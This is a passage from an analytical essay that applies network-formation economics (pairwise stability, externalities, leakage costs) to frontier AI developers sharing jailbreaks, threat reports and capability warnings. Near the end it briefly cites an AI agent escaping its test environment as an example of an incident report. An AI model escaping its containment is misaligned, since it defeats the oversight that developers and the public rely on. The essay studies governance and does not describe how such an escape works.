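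The proof uses an example with three developers, who produce 1 in total if they have one link, 1.1 if they have two, and 1 if they have all three. (The extra 0.1 could be any positive amount below one sixth.) The two-link network is therefore efficient. With one link, the two properties require the linked pair to get 0.5 each, and with three links everyone gets a third. The developer in the middle of the two-link network must get at least 0.5, or it would cut a link and take 0.5 as half of a pair. This leaves at most 0.6 for the two at the ends, or 0.3 each. They can get a third each by forming the third link, so they form it, and the total falls from 1.1 to 1.

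Giving up anonymity does not rescue the result. Jackson and Wolinsky proved a second version without it, in which two members may pay each other when they form a link, and the conflict remains. Component balance is the condition that matters. Without it, every developer could receive an equal share of the total, wherever it stood in the network, and then all of them would want the total to be as high as possible. In the six-developer example, each would get about 0.67 from the star. In general, though, an equal split means giving a share to companies that have no links and produce nothing, which commercial rivals are unlikely to volunteer for. (Paying only the centre of a star is a more modest idea.)

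The theorem still allows efficient networks to be stable in many cases. In the connections model, stability and efficiency don't conflict while c is below δ − δ², and from there up to δ the efficient network, a star, is stable, though other networks may be too. But Jackson and Wolinsky point out that the values in their proof are not at all implausible, and that the conflict persists when those values change slightly.

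### What pairwise stability leaves out

Pairwise stability checks one link at a time. Suppose a developer has two links that each bring in 0.7 a year, and a sharing team that costs 1.5 a year however many links it has. The developer loses 0.1 a year overall. Cutting one link would raise the loss to 0.8, so the network can be pairwise stable, even though the developer would do better to cut both links and close the team. Sadler and Golub (2022), in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, use a stricter condition, pairwise Nash stability, which also rules out networks where someone would gain by dropping several links at once. The ring of six meets this condition, since a developer that dropped both its links would go from 0.425 to 0.

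Sometimes no network is stable. Suppose developer A would rather share with B than with C, B would rather share with C than with A, and C would rather share with A than with B. Each gets a payoff of 2 from a link with only its preferred partner, 1.5 from links with both, 1 from a link with only the other partner, and 0 from no links. If only A and B are linked, B can improve from 1 to 1.5 by adding C, who also gains. B then drops A and gets 2. C now has only its less preferred partner, so it adds A and drops B. A then adds B and drops C for the same reason, which restores the original network, and the cycle repeats. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Stability of Networks under Limited Farsightedness*, call such patterns closed cycles, meaning sets of networks that the members keep moving between and never leave. Every situation has at least one closed cycle if we count a stable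 network as a cycle of one. The theory therefore always makes a prediction, but it may only be that the members will keep changing their links.

A stable network can become unstable if its members are allowed to make several changes at once. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, a link is a joint project, and everyone divides a fixed amount of time equally among their projects. (A developer's safety staff face something similar if they have to serve several partners.) With four people, everyone working with everyone is pairwise stable and gives each person about 2.33. If two of them could drop all their other projects at once and work only with each other, they would each get 3. But two separate pairs are not stable either, because a person in one pair and a person in the other can each raise their payoff to 3.25 by starting a project together. If pairs can drop any set of projects at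 once, no network in this model is stable.

Joint moves can also help. From the empty network, our six developers would all gain by agreeing to form the ring in one step. Pairwise stability doesn't cover such a move, since it allows only two parties to act together. But the members of the FMF did something similar in March 2025, when they formed 15 links through a single agreement.

The remaining limitation of pairwise stability is that it does not require anyone to think about what others will do next, which is why *Network Data* (2019) calls it "non-strategic/myopic". A developer might turn down a link that looks profitable today because it expects the link to prompt others that leave it worse off. It might also accept a loss now because it expects later changes in the network to leave it better off.

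Herings and colleagues show how much foresight the second kind of reasoning can require. In their investment game, each link lowers the payoff of both its parties by 1, and nobody receives anything until every pair is linked, when each of the n players receives n. With six developers, each would give up 5 and receive 6. Only the empty and complete networks are pairwise stable. To get from the empty network to the complete one by adding one link at a time, the developers would have to accept losses on the first 14 links because they foresaw the gain from the fifteenth. Players who look fewer than 15 steps ahead have no reason to form the first link.

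The short-sighted analysis is still useful when people look ahead. Herings and colleagues proved that, however many steps ahead people look, some set of networks drawn only from the short-sighted closed cycles is stable in their sense. Foresight often narrows the list of predicted networks, but it can also stabilize some networks that short-sighted players would leave.

How far ahead competing firms look can considerably change which network is predicted to form. In *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation*, Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2021) studied firms that form research partnerships. They predict that firms with unlimited foresight will split into two groups, with three quarters of the firms in the larger one. If all the firms have the same limited foresight, that network is no longer stable, but the pairwise stable network, which has two groups of nearly equal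 size, is stable.

*Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents* (Song and van der Schaar, 2015) gives the most optimistic result about foresight. In its model, pairs meet at random repeatedly, and everyone sees some public information about past events. If the members are patient enough, any network that gives each of them a positive payoff can last, because members can punish those who deviate. The ring of six qualifies, since everyone in it gets 0.425. The star does not qualify, however patient its members are, because its centre would have a permanent payoff of −0.5.

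Earlier work that also assumed foresight had less encouraging results. Song and van der Schaar attribute the difference mainly to their public signal, which lets members respond to past behaviour even if they know only part of it. Frontier developers would find such a signal hard to reproduce, because a company can see whether a rival still belongs to the FMF, but can't easily see whether it is holding back findings.

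*How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation* reports computer simulations of the co-author model in which people look only a limited number of steps ahead. It finds that they can overcome the conflict between stability and efficiency, but only if the network is small enough. This is mildly encouraging, because there are few frontier developers.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments can test these ideas more cleanly than real networks can, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every link. In *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019) split 144 people equally between two games, both played in groups of three. Two players formed a link by clicking on each other, and either could break it with another click. Players earned points every second, and the amount depended on the network at that moment. Each person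 played 20 rounds of 30 seconds, with new partners every round.

In the first game, the complete network gave each player 22 points a second. With a single link, the two linked players got 30 each and the third got 6. Either linked player could get 32 by also linking with the third. But the other two would then get 17 each, and they could raise this to 22 by linking with each other, which would leave everyone with 22. Only the complete network is pairwise stable in this game. A single link is stable only if the linked players foresee that adding a second link would eventually reduce their own points from 30 to 22.

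In the second game the experimenters changed only the payoffs of the two-link networks, which reversed the prediction. The single-link networks were now pairwise stable, and the complete network was stable only for players who looked ahead and were cautious about how the others would react.

| Network | Chance of lasting another second, first game | Chance of lasting another second, second game |
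|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| One link | 0.68 | 0.89 (pairwise stable) |
| Two links | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Complete | 0.92 (pairwise stable) | 0.79 |

The pairwise stable network was the most durable in both games. The differences per second were small, but they accumulated. In the first game, 19% of complete networks lasted at least 15 seconds, compared with 4% of single links. The networks that depended on foresight were clearly more durable than the unstable ones, and the gap between them and the pairwise stable networks shrank as people gained experience. Developers deal with each other for years and have time to learn, so foresight may matter more among them than it did in the laboratory.

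This is good evidence that pairwise stable networks last once they exist. It is weaker evidence about whether people reach them, because each round started from a randomly chosen network. It is also weaker evidence about the conflict between stability and efficiency, because every network except the empty one had the same total payoff.

Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016), in *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, tested two theories, that people forming links are short-sighted and that they have perfect foresight, and found evidence against both. They paid participants only for the final network and set strict rules for the timing of moves. Networks that were stable according to one of the theories did not emerge if participants could undermine them by looking a few steps ahead. When several networks were pairwise stable, which one emerged depended on how much foresight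 each required, not on which was most efficient.

*Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions* (Mantovani, 2012) reports three experiments, one of them on network formation, in which most people could look only two to four steps ahead. To form every link in the investment game, starting from none, three players would have to look three steps ahead, which only some of these people could do. Six players would have to look fifteen steps ahead, well beyond that range. Companies with strategy departments can presumably look further than students in a laboratory, but perhaps not fifteen moves ahead when each move depends on a rival.

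Teteryatnikova and Tremewan describe an experiment by Van Dolder and Buskens in which groups often left one stable network when they could eventually reach a more efficient one. This seems to conflict with Kirchsteiger and colleagues' finding that efficiency did not drive the choice of network. The results may differ because Van Dolder and Buskens paid people continuously and let them change links at any time, so a group could try a change and continue from the resulting network.

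Stars seem to be rare. Song and van der Schaar cite several experiments in which a star formed in only a small fraction of cases. At least some of those experiments let people form links without a partner's consent, so they are weak evidence about links that both sides must agree to. But we would expect stars to be rare if the person in the middle bears most of the costs.

*An Experimental Study of Decentralized Link Formation with Competition* (Comola and Fafchamps, 2015) reports the highest success rate, with players reaching a stable configuration in 86% of games. Players who made poor choices mostly did so because they overthought the problem or were reluctant to accept a link with someone who had been disloyal earlier in the game. Neither motive appears in Jackson and Wolinsky's definition, and the second could matter a lot among companies with a history of public quarrels. Games also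 went faster when players had complete information, because they didn't bother to propose links that they could see were hopeless. Before two developers form a link, however, neither knows what the other has found, so neither can be sure what the link would be worth.

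## Does a link between two developers help or hurt the others, and does that leave too few links?

Two developers deciding whether to form a link have little reason to consider how it affects others. We would therefore expect too few links to form if links help the developers left out, and too many if links hurt those developers. This expectation is mostly right, but only under conditions that real developers may not meet. It is also unclear whether sharing safety findings helps or hurts the developers left out.

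The argument is simplest for a single link. Suppose A and B have a link in a pairwise stable network. Because the network is stable, neither would gain by cutting the link. If externalities are also positive, no other developer would gain either, so cutting it could not raise the developers' total payoff.

### From one link to a whole network

Buechel and Hellmann (2012), in *Under-connected and over-connected networks*, extended this argument to any number of links. By their definition, externalities are positive if a new link between two members never lowers the payoff of a third, whatever other links exist at the time. They proved that no pairwise Nash stable network is then over-connected. (Pairwise Nash stability is the stricter condition from the last section, under which no member would gain by dropping several of its links at once.)

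To see why, suppose we remove any set of links, starting with C's own links in the set. C doesn't gain from losing these, because the network is pairwise Nash stable. We then remove the remaining links, which are between other members. C doesn't gain from this either, because externalities are positive. The same reasoning applies to every member, so nobody is better off and the total cannot have risen.

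Ordinary pairwise stability is enough if payoffs are also concave, meaning that a link never becomes more valuable to a member as that member adds others. The developer with a sharing team, from the last section, breaks this condition because it must fund the whole team to form its first link, so a second link is worth more to it once the first exists. Real developers probably have such fixed costs, for lawyers as well as staff, so the version with pairwise Nash stability suits them better.

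That version applies directly to the FMF. If no member would gain by leaving the agreement on its own, and sharing among the remaining members never hurts a company outside it, then dissolving the agreement would not help any of the six.

For negative externalities, where a new link never raises a third member's payoff, Buechel and Hellmann proved that no stable network is under-connected, but this result needs more conditions than the one for positive externalities. Payoffs must be concave, the total must be the plain sum of the members' payoffs, and the two parties to a link must be able to pay each other, so that they form or keep a link whenever it raises their joint payoff.

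The payments matter because, without them, a developer can refuse a link that would help its partner far more than it would hurt itself, as A did in the jailbreak example. Such refusals can leave good links missing even when every link hurts outsiders. Concavity matters because, without it, several missing links could be worth adding together even if none is worth adding alone.

The result in an earlier version, *Under-connected and Over-connected Networks* (Buechel and Hellmann, 2009), can hold without the payments if every link is either good for both parties or bad for both. A link between two developers of similar size and ability might meet this condition, but a link between a start-up and Google probably would not, because the start-up would receive much more information than it could send.

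### What "not over-connected" leaves open

A stable network can have more links than the efficient network without being over-connected. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the stable ring of six developers has six links and the efficient star has five. The connections model has positive externalities, because a new link can only shorten other developers' paths. Its payoffs are also concave, so removing links from the ring can't raise its total payoff of 2.55.

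Adding links doesn't help either. Linking two developers on opposite sides of the ring would lower the total to 2.10, and linking two who are two steps apart would lower it to 2.35. Adding more than one link gives a total of at most 1.9. The ring is therefore neither over-connected nor under-connected, but its total is well below the star's 4.0. To do better, the developers would have to rearrange their links, and a subsidy or tax on links would not easily make them do that.

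Buechel and Hellmann discuss a stranger case, taken from Jackson and Wolinsky, in which a stable network of 16 members has 18 links, while the efficient network, a star, has only 15. Yet adding another link to the stable network would raise the members' total welfare. Someone who could only encourage or discourage links would therefore want more of them, even though the best network designed from scratch would have fewer.

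The result for positive externalities implies that a complete network, if stable, must be efficient, because every other network is a part of it. The six FMF members nominally form a complete network. If that network is stable and externalities among the six are positive, any missing links must involve developers outside the forum, such as SpaceXAI.

### Six developers and one number for everyone else

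Suppose there are six developers, and a link gives each of its two parties a gain of g after link costs. (In this section g is an amount, not a network.) The link also changes the payoff of each of the other four developers by h, the externality. The two parties form the link if g is at least 0, but the link raises the six developers' total payoff only if 2g + 4h is above 0.

| | Others gain (h = 0.2) | Others lose (h = −0.2) |
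|---|---|---|
| The pair forms the link if | g ≥ 0 | g ≥ 0 |
| The link raises the developers' total if | g > −0.4 | g > 0.4 |
| What goes wrong | Links with g between −0.4 and 0 are missing, though worth having | Links with g between 0 and 0.4 form, though the developers lose overall |

Small effects on outsiders add up because each link has more outsiders than partners. Suppose h is 0.2 and every link has g = −0.1. No pair will form a link, so everyone gets 0. If all 15 links existed, each developer would lose 0.5 on its own five links and gain 2.0 from the ten links between others, for a net gain of 1.5. If instead g is 0.1 and h is −0.2, every pair forms a link and each developer ends up with −1.5. A developer that cut its five links would fall to −2.0, because it would lose the 0.5 they bring and still be harmed by the other ten.

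The public may also benefit from a link, by an amount p. The link then raises the combined total for developers and the public if 2g + 4h + p is above 0. Suppose h is −0.2, so each link harms the other developers by 0.8 in total. If p is 0.5, links with g between 0 and 0.15 form even though they do more harm than good. If p is 0.8, the public's gain offsets the other developers' loss, so pairs form only the links that raise the combined total. If p is 1.2, links with g between −0.2 and 0 would also raise the total but don't form, so there are too few links even though every link hurts the other developers.

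In this example, developers form too few links if 4h + p is positive and too many if it is negative. If p is large enough, they form too few even if h is negative. But p could also be negative if sharing speeds up the development of dangerous models.

### Do developers benefit from safer rivals?

One reason to expect a positive h is that developers share the consequences of serious accidents. Felstead suggests that fear of costly regulatory action may give developers some profit motive to make AI safe. New rules usually apply to a whole industry, so each developer has a reason to want its rivals' models to be safe, even if it shares no safety information with them.

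Economic models of AI races often assume an extreme form of shared risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), for example, assumes that a catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys what all of them hope to earn. With three equal developers, A, B and C, each bears only a third of the expected loss that its own model creates. If A and B share a finding that makes their models safer, C receives a third of the benefit without contributing.

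Preventing less serious failures may instead hurt other developers. If A's chatbot embarrasses a large customer, the customer may move to C, so C may lose a sale if a finding from B prevents the embarrassment. The sign of h therefore probably depends on how bad the prevented accident would have been, because minor failures mostly move customers between developers, while disasters threaten all of them. This suggests that sharing information about biological weapons or loss of control is more likely to help other developers than sharing information about offensive jokes.

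### What research partnerships do to competitors

Most formal work on links between competitors concerns research partnerships that lower production costs. In the standard model, from *R&D Networks* (Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez, 2001), firms choose their partners, then how much research to do, then how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, and partners get the full benefit of each other's research.

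The formulas in *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón, 2025), which extends this model, give the effect of one link. Suppose each of six firms does enough research to cut its unit cost by 1. If firms A and B form a link, each gets a further cut of 1 from the other's research. A and B then each produce 5/7 of a unit more, and the other four each produce 2/7 of a unit less. A firm's profit before research costs is the square of its output, so the other four lose profit and h is negative.

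If all six firms started with the same output, though, A and B would gain more profit than the other four lose, and customers would get a lower price. The link would therefore be good overall, as long as the firms keep doing the same amount of research.

In the earlier version of *R&D Networks*, Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2000) found that each firm's research effort falls as competitors collaborate more. In a market of six firms, a firm with no partners can raise its output by 6/7 by cutting its own costs by 1. A firm with five partners passes the same cut to all its competitors, so its output rises by only 1/7 and it has much less reason to do research. They also found that social welfare is highest at an intermediate level of collaboration. The complete network, in which every firm is linked to every other, is still stable, so competing firms may form too many links. If the firms sell in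 separate markets, research effort rises with collaboration, and the complete network is both stable and best for welfare.

Competitors may also form links to gain an advantage over other firms. Goyal and Joshi (2003), in *Networks of collaboration in oligopoly*, found that firms use collaboration this way and that stable networks are often lopsided. One stable pattern is the dominant group, in which some firms are all linked to each other and the rest have no links. If we count only the FMF agreement, the American part of the developers' network has this shape, with SpaceXAI outside the group. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because personal hostility or the forum's history could have produced the same pattern.

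Models of this kind can also violate the conditions of Buechel and Hellmann's theorem for negative externalities. Profit in these models is the square of output, so a further cost cut is worth more to a firm that already produces a lot. If research effort stays fixed, each link a firm forms makes its next one more valuable, which violates the concavity condition. So we can't use the theorem to rule out that a network of competing firms has too few links.

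Competition across several markets helps to explain why some links are missing. An earlier result was that firms competing in a single market will all link with each other if links cost almost nothing. Billand, Bravard and colleagues (2010), in *Networks of Collaboration in Multi-market Oligopolies*, found that this no longer holds when the firms meet in several markets, because a link that helps a firm in one market can hurt it in another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing as well as AI, so a link that makes sense to their safety teams might look worse to the rest of the company.

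In Heydari and colleagues' model, some firms can be better at research than others. The weaker firm in a pair gains more from a link, and the stronger firm loses from it if the gap is large enough, even though links are free to form. In simulations with two types of firm, strong and weak, firms link only with others of their own type. This could help explain why smaller developers are missing from the network of safety links. They also found that the divided network gives higher welfare than the complete one, but their measure of welfare covers only profits and consumers' gains from cheaper products, not the harm that an insecure model from a small developer could do to the public.

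These models probably overstate how much safety sharing hurts competitors. A shared jailbreak doesn't make the recipient's AI system cheaper to run, and it wins the recipient few customers unless customers pay for safety. The models fit the sharing of alignment methods better, since these methods can improve the product.

The effect on research effort may apply more widely. If A spends heavily on finding jailbreaks and must share every one it finds with five rivals, it gains less of an advantage from the search and may spend less on it. But if A benefits when its rivals' models are safe, sharing makes each discovery more valuable to A, and it may search more. So the sign of h also affects how many findings there are to share.

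Another model suggests that firms may give up good links too soon. König, Battiston and colleagues (2007), in *On Algebraic Graph Theory and the Dynamics of Innovation Networks*, simulated firms whose stock of knowledge grows through research collaboration. Firms acting selfishly formed an efficient network only if they waited long enough before judging whether to keep a link. A developer that reviews its sharing arrangements every quarter might drop one whose main benefit is a single important warning every few years.

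Data on real alliances can show whether firms form links in the way such models predict. *The Rise and Fall of R&D Networks* (2013) uses alliance data to study how firms choose partners and whether newcomers choose differently from established firms. But records of who chose whom don't show how much an alliance helped or hurt the firms outside it. Even a good estimate of that effect would come from partnerships meant to improve products, and h could have a different sign when developers share safety findings.

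### Safety findings that make models more capable

Some safety research also improves models' general capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data that people have not labelled. This method can help make models more robust and easier to monitor, but it can also make them more accurate and able to learn from less data. Making models more truthful has a similar side effect. The paper recommends that safety researchers report how their methods affect general capabilities as well as safety.

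*Safetywashing* (2024) goes further and argues that developers should not claim to have improved safety unless they have made "differential progress", meaning progress on safety beyond what greater capability brings by itself. By this standard, two developers who exchange a method that mostly improves their products have an ordinary research partnership. It would hurt their competitors, as such partnerships usually do, and might also hurt the public if the method brought dangerous capabilities closer.

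These warnings apply mainly to methods, and much less to threat reports or jailbreaks.

### Do developers take more risks when they feel safer?

A developer that learns how to make its models safer may decide to develop them faster. Gan's model includes this response. Developers divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Faster research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn about safety before models become dangerous.

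Gan calibrates the model to a worked example, not a forecast, in which three racing developers have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. He supposes that safety research produces knowledge 25% faster. If the developers kept their old pace, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the faster rates of learning Gan tries, the developers' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

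Sharing safety findings should have a similar effect, since every developer would learn faster. In Gan's model, greater risk-taking reduces the benefit to everyone else but doesn't reverse it. This conclusion depends on the calibration, and the model treats all developers alike. Only the two linked developers would learn from a private link, so the others might face faster rivals without learning anything themselves.

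Gan also finds, surprisingly, that sharing capability findings could slow the race. If every developer published all of its findings immediately, each developer's research would advance everyone equally, so nobody could get ahead by racing. The developers would then slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In the calibration, the dangerous period of development would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

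If developers A and B shared capability findings only with each other, they could still get ahead of C, so all three would keep a reason to race. Gan notes that even delayed publication would give the publisher a head start.

### When a warning tells rivals they are behind

A warning about a dangerous capability can also increase risk-taking because it suggests that the sender has made progress. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it started a programme to help defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to show that a warning can also advertise a technical advance. It isn't known whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI has reported that it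 began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

In Ding's model, developer A may find evidence that its AI system is dangerous, and only A knows whether its research is far advanced. If A publishes a warning, defenders take precautions that make an accident less likely. A's rival, B, also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up. The confirmed danger gives B a reason to be careful. But advanced projects find such evidence more often, so the warning also suggests that B needs to catch up.

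B's best response is often to speed up after some warnings and not others. An advanced developer has the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often than a less advanced one. If B sped up after every warning, so many advanced developers would stay silent that most warnings would come from developers B gains little by racing.

Ding proves that warnings make accidents less likely on balance if A's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident, even though warnings sometimes provoke B into a chase. A would suffer from an accident too, so it would not take on the burden of warning unless the precautions prevented more harm than the chase caused. Outside rewards, such as subsidies or good publicity, remove this guarantee, as Ding's numerical example shows.

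| Outside reward for a warning | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a reward, there are too few warnings, because A ignores B's losses from an accident, which in this example are four times A's own. A moderate reward helps, but a large one makes accidents more likely than if nobody could warn. These changes are all small compared with the 3.6% chance of an accident without warnings.

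In the example, when the reward is 3.25, a confidential channel that also lets A warn defenders without B knowing reduces the chance of an accident by 0.159 percentage points, compared with 0.024 without it. But a link between rivals does not offer this confidentiality, because when an FMF member warns the other members about its own model, the recipients are the companies most likely to try to catch up. Developers outside the forum may never hear of the warning.

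### Does knowing more about rivals make a race safer?

Race models differ on what happens when developers know more about each other. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model comparing teams that know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. They concluded that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and others' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) built on the full-information version of this model.

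Two models suggest that knowing what rivals are doing can also make restraint easier. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals do. If firms can't properly observe whether others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will give up first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers developers who have agreed to slow down together but can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer the capabilities stay hidden, the bigger the lead a cheater can build before anyone responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

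These conclusions are compatible because the models describe different situations. News of a rival's progress is dangerous when developers are racing and nobody intends to stop, and useful when they would like to slow down but can't trust each other. The same warning about a dangerous capability could therefore make outsiders and the public worse off today and better off under an agreement to slow down.

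Developers outside a link may also take more risks because they feel left behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people raced each other and chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice carried a risk to the person making it, and the experimenters varied the size of that risk. Participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. The main findings were exploratory, and people in a laboratory may behave differently from companies with boards and lawyers. Still, if links help some developers get ahead, this would be a reason to expect harm from the developers left out.

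The pattern of competition may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates large populations of developers who either always take safety precautions or never do. Those who skip precautions move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. In a short race where skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, if the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were careful.

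Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. It changed little when every developer competed with every other, or when each had the same number of competitors. The links in this model represent competition, not sharing, so the result isn't direct evidence about safety links. It is also discouraging for frontier developers, since there are only a handful of them and nearly all compete with each other.

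### Which findings help the others?

No one seems to have estimated h for safety findings, so we have to judge its sign from these arguments. It probably varies a lot between kinds of finding.

For threat reports, h is probably positive. The reports contain little that would improve a model, and stopping an attacker at one company may prevent a theft or an accident that would hurt the rest. But an attacker who fails at a well-defended developer may move on to one that never received the report. The public probably benefits from sharing too, so developers are more likely to share too few threat reports than too many.

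Jailbreaks are similar, though a safer model might win its developer a few customers at other developers' expense. The harm a serious jailbreak could do to the public is probably much larger than this loss of business. So even if h is slightly negative for jailbreaks, 4h + p is likely to be positive.

Incident reports may prevent accidents that would hurt the whole industry. They are also less likely than warnings about new capabilities to make rivals hurry, because an incident such as an agent escaping its test environment is embarrassing as well as impressive. Here too, h is more likely to be positive than negative.

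The effect of sharing alignment methods is harder to judge. It could prevent accidents, but it could also improve the partners' products, draw customers away from other developers and encourage the partners to move faster. The FMF's agreement does not list methods among the information to be shared, which limits this risk for outsiders, though members may exchange some anyway.

Warnings about dangerous capabilities are the hardest case, because both h and p could have either sign. A warning that gives defenders time to prepare could be worth more to the public than many shared jailbreaks. But if it mainly persuades five rivals to hurry, it would leave the public and the developers outside the forum worse off. Ding's result is somewhat reassuring about warnings that developers give without outside reward, but it assumes that an accident would also hurt the sender. A developer whose own users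 are well protected might send a warning that puts everyone else in more danger.

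## Are the costs of a link borne only by the two developers who form it?

The last section covered how a link between two developers affects the others through accidents and competition. It treated the link's cost as the connections model does. In that model, developer i bears a cost cᵢⱼ to maintain its link with j, and j bears its own cost for the same link. Jackson and Wolinsky allow these costs to vary from pair to pair, although they prove their main results for a single cost c. In both cases, they assume that only i and j bear the cost of their link, and that this cost doesn't depend on which other links exist. Economists still routinely make these assumptions. In *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures*, for example, each end of a link bears the same fixed cost.

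The assumption that only the two developers who form a link bear its costs is doubtful, because those costs include lost secrecy. After A tells B its findings, how well they stay secret depends on whom B talks to, and A does not control that.

### Costs that stay between the two

Some costs of sharing fit the assumption well. An engineer at A writes up a finding, a lawyer checks it, and an engineer at B reads it and tests B's model. This work takes about as long whether or not A also shares with C. The same goes for secure systems that A sets up only for B, such as accounts and access controls for its staff.

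The loss from making a partner a stronger rival mostly fits too. If A helps B fix a flaw that was driving B's customers to A, A loses those customers, and it can weigh that loss before it agrees to the link. (C may lose customers as well, but that is one of the externalities from the last section, not part of what A and B pay.)

The cost of staff time doesn't fall only on the two linked developers when one of them can't easily hire more staff. Few people can judge whether a report about biological weapons is serious. If B has one such expert and takes on a third partner, its first two partners wait longer for answers, so they bear part of the cost of a link they had no say in.

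Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, in which people divide a fixed amount of time equally among joint projects, works this way. If person i has nᵢ projects and person j has nⱼ, a project between them is worth

1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ)

to each of them. The first two terms are the time each puts in, and the last is a bonus for working together, which shrinks as either gets busier. Links have no direct cost in this model. A new project costs i something only because it weakens i's existing projects, but it weakens them for i's existing partners too.

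With an even number of people, the efficient network consists of separate pairs. With six people, three pairs would give everyone a payoff of 3. The stable networks instead consist of fully linked groups, where each group has at least roughly the square of the number of members in the next-largest group. Everyone working with everyone is stable and gives each of the six people 2.2. A group of four and a separate pair is also stable, and gives 2.33 to each member of the group and 3 to each member of the pair. Jackson and Wolinsky conclude that stable networks in this model tend to have too many links, because people only partly consider the harm that a new project does to their existing partners.

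*A degree-distance-based connections model with negative and positive externalities* (Möhlmeier, Rusinowska and Tanimura, 2013) combines this model with the connections model, so that a busy partner is worth less but indirect connections still have value. In the combined model, some networks made up of separate groups can be efficient, which they cannot be in the original connections model.

### Leakage through a partner's other links

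Leakage is the spread of shared information beyond the intended partner, or its use for purposes other than safety. If B knows one of A's findings and then forms a link with C, the finding becomes more likely to reach C. A can therefore lose secrecy because of a link that only B and C chose.

A link can also harm people outside the two developers. If a finding about biological weapons leaks to an attacker, the public suffers most of the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for the results of biological safety tests, under which developers would publish some information, disclose some only to trusted experts and keep the rest private. Users may also lose some privacy. According to the Forum's *Privacy Notice*, the information members share is mostly technical, but it can include users' prompts, the model's outputs and online identifiers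 connected with suspected misuse.

Evidence from AI companies shows that they worry about leakage, but not that it has happened. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in May 2026 that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear "competitive disadvantage", among other things. It built its legal and technical systems partly to protect members' intellectual property. Leakage is also a concern in links with governments. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks Congress to clarify when sensitive information that companies volunteer to government agencies might become public. No finding is publicly known to have leaked from the forum, but a developer that suffered a leak would have little reason to disclose it.

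A small example with invented numbers shows how leakage can affect a network. Suppose each of six developers gains 0.30 from a link, minus 0.12 for every other link its partner holds. A link is then worth having if the partner has two other links (0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06), but not if it has three (0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06).

| Network | Payoff of each developer | Total for the developers | Pairwise stable? |
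|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs | 0.30 | 1.80 | No |
| Two links each | 0.36 | 2.16 | No |
| Three links each | 0.18 | 1.08 | Yes |
| Group of four and a separate pair | 0.18 in the group, 0.30 in the pair | 1.32 | Yes |
| All 15 links | −0.90 | −5.40 | No |

When everyone has three links, a developer that cuts one loses 0.06. A developer that adds a fourth also loses 0.06, because its new partner already has three others. So the network is stable, although each developer gets only half of what it would get if everyone had two links.

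The developers can't stay at two links each, because any two without a link would each gain 0.06 by forming one. But each of them already has two partners, and the new link makes those partners lose 0.12 apiece, or 0.48 in all, so the developers' total falls by 0.36. Once everyone has added a third link, the network is over-connected, because removing three links, so that each developer loses one, would double the total. With a fixed link cost and no leakage, the same six developers would form all 15 links, which would be efficient for them.

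The network with a group of four and a separate pair is stable for a different reason. A member of the group would gain 0.18 from linking with a developer in the pair, which has only one other link. But the developer in the pair would lose 0.06, because its new partner would have three other links, so it would refuse. A developer outside the FMF could be wary of linking with one member for a similar reason, since that member shares with five other companies.

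In *Network formation under negative degree-based externalities*, Morrill studied networks of this type, in which a partner is worth less the more partners it has. He found that the stable and efficient networks generally differ, but that they coincide when partners can pay each other. The example shows why payments might help. A developer loses 0.12 if its partner accepts a third link, while the partner gains only 0.06 from it, so both are better off if the developer pays the partner 0.07 to turn the link down.

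The cost of a link can also depend on the partner's popularity. In *Selfish Network Creation with Non-Uniform Edge Cost* (Chauhan, Lenzner and colleagues, 2017), it is proportional to the popularity of the participant at the other end. The paper proves that, in the most general version of its model, the worst stable network costs at most a fixed multiple of the best one, however many participants there are. This limit on the harm from selfish choices may not hold for developers, because in the type of model the paper builds on, one party can form a link without the other's consent.

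### What if the partner's partner already knows?

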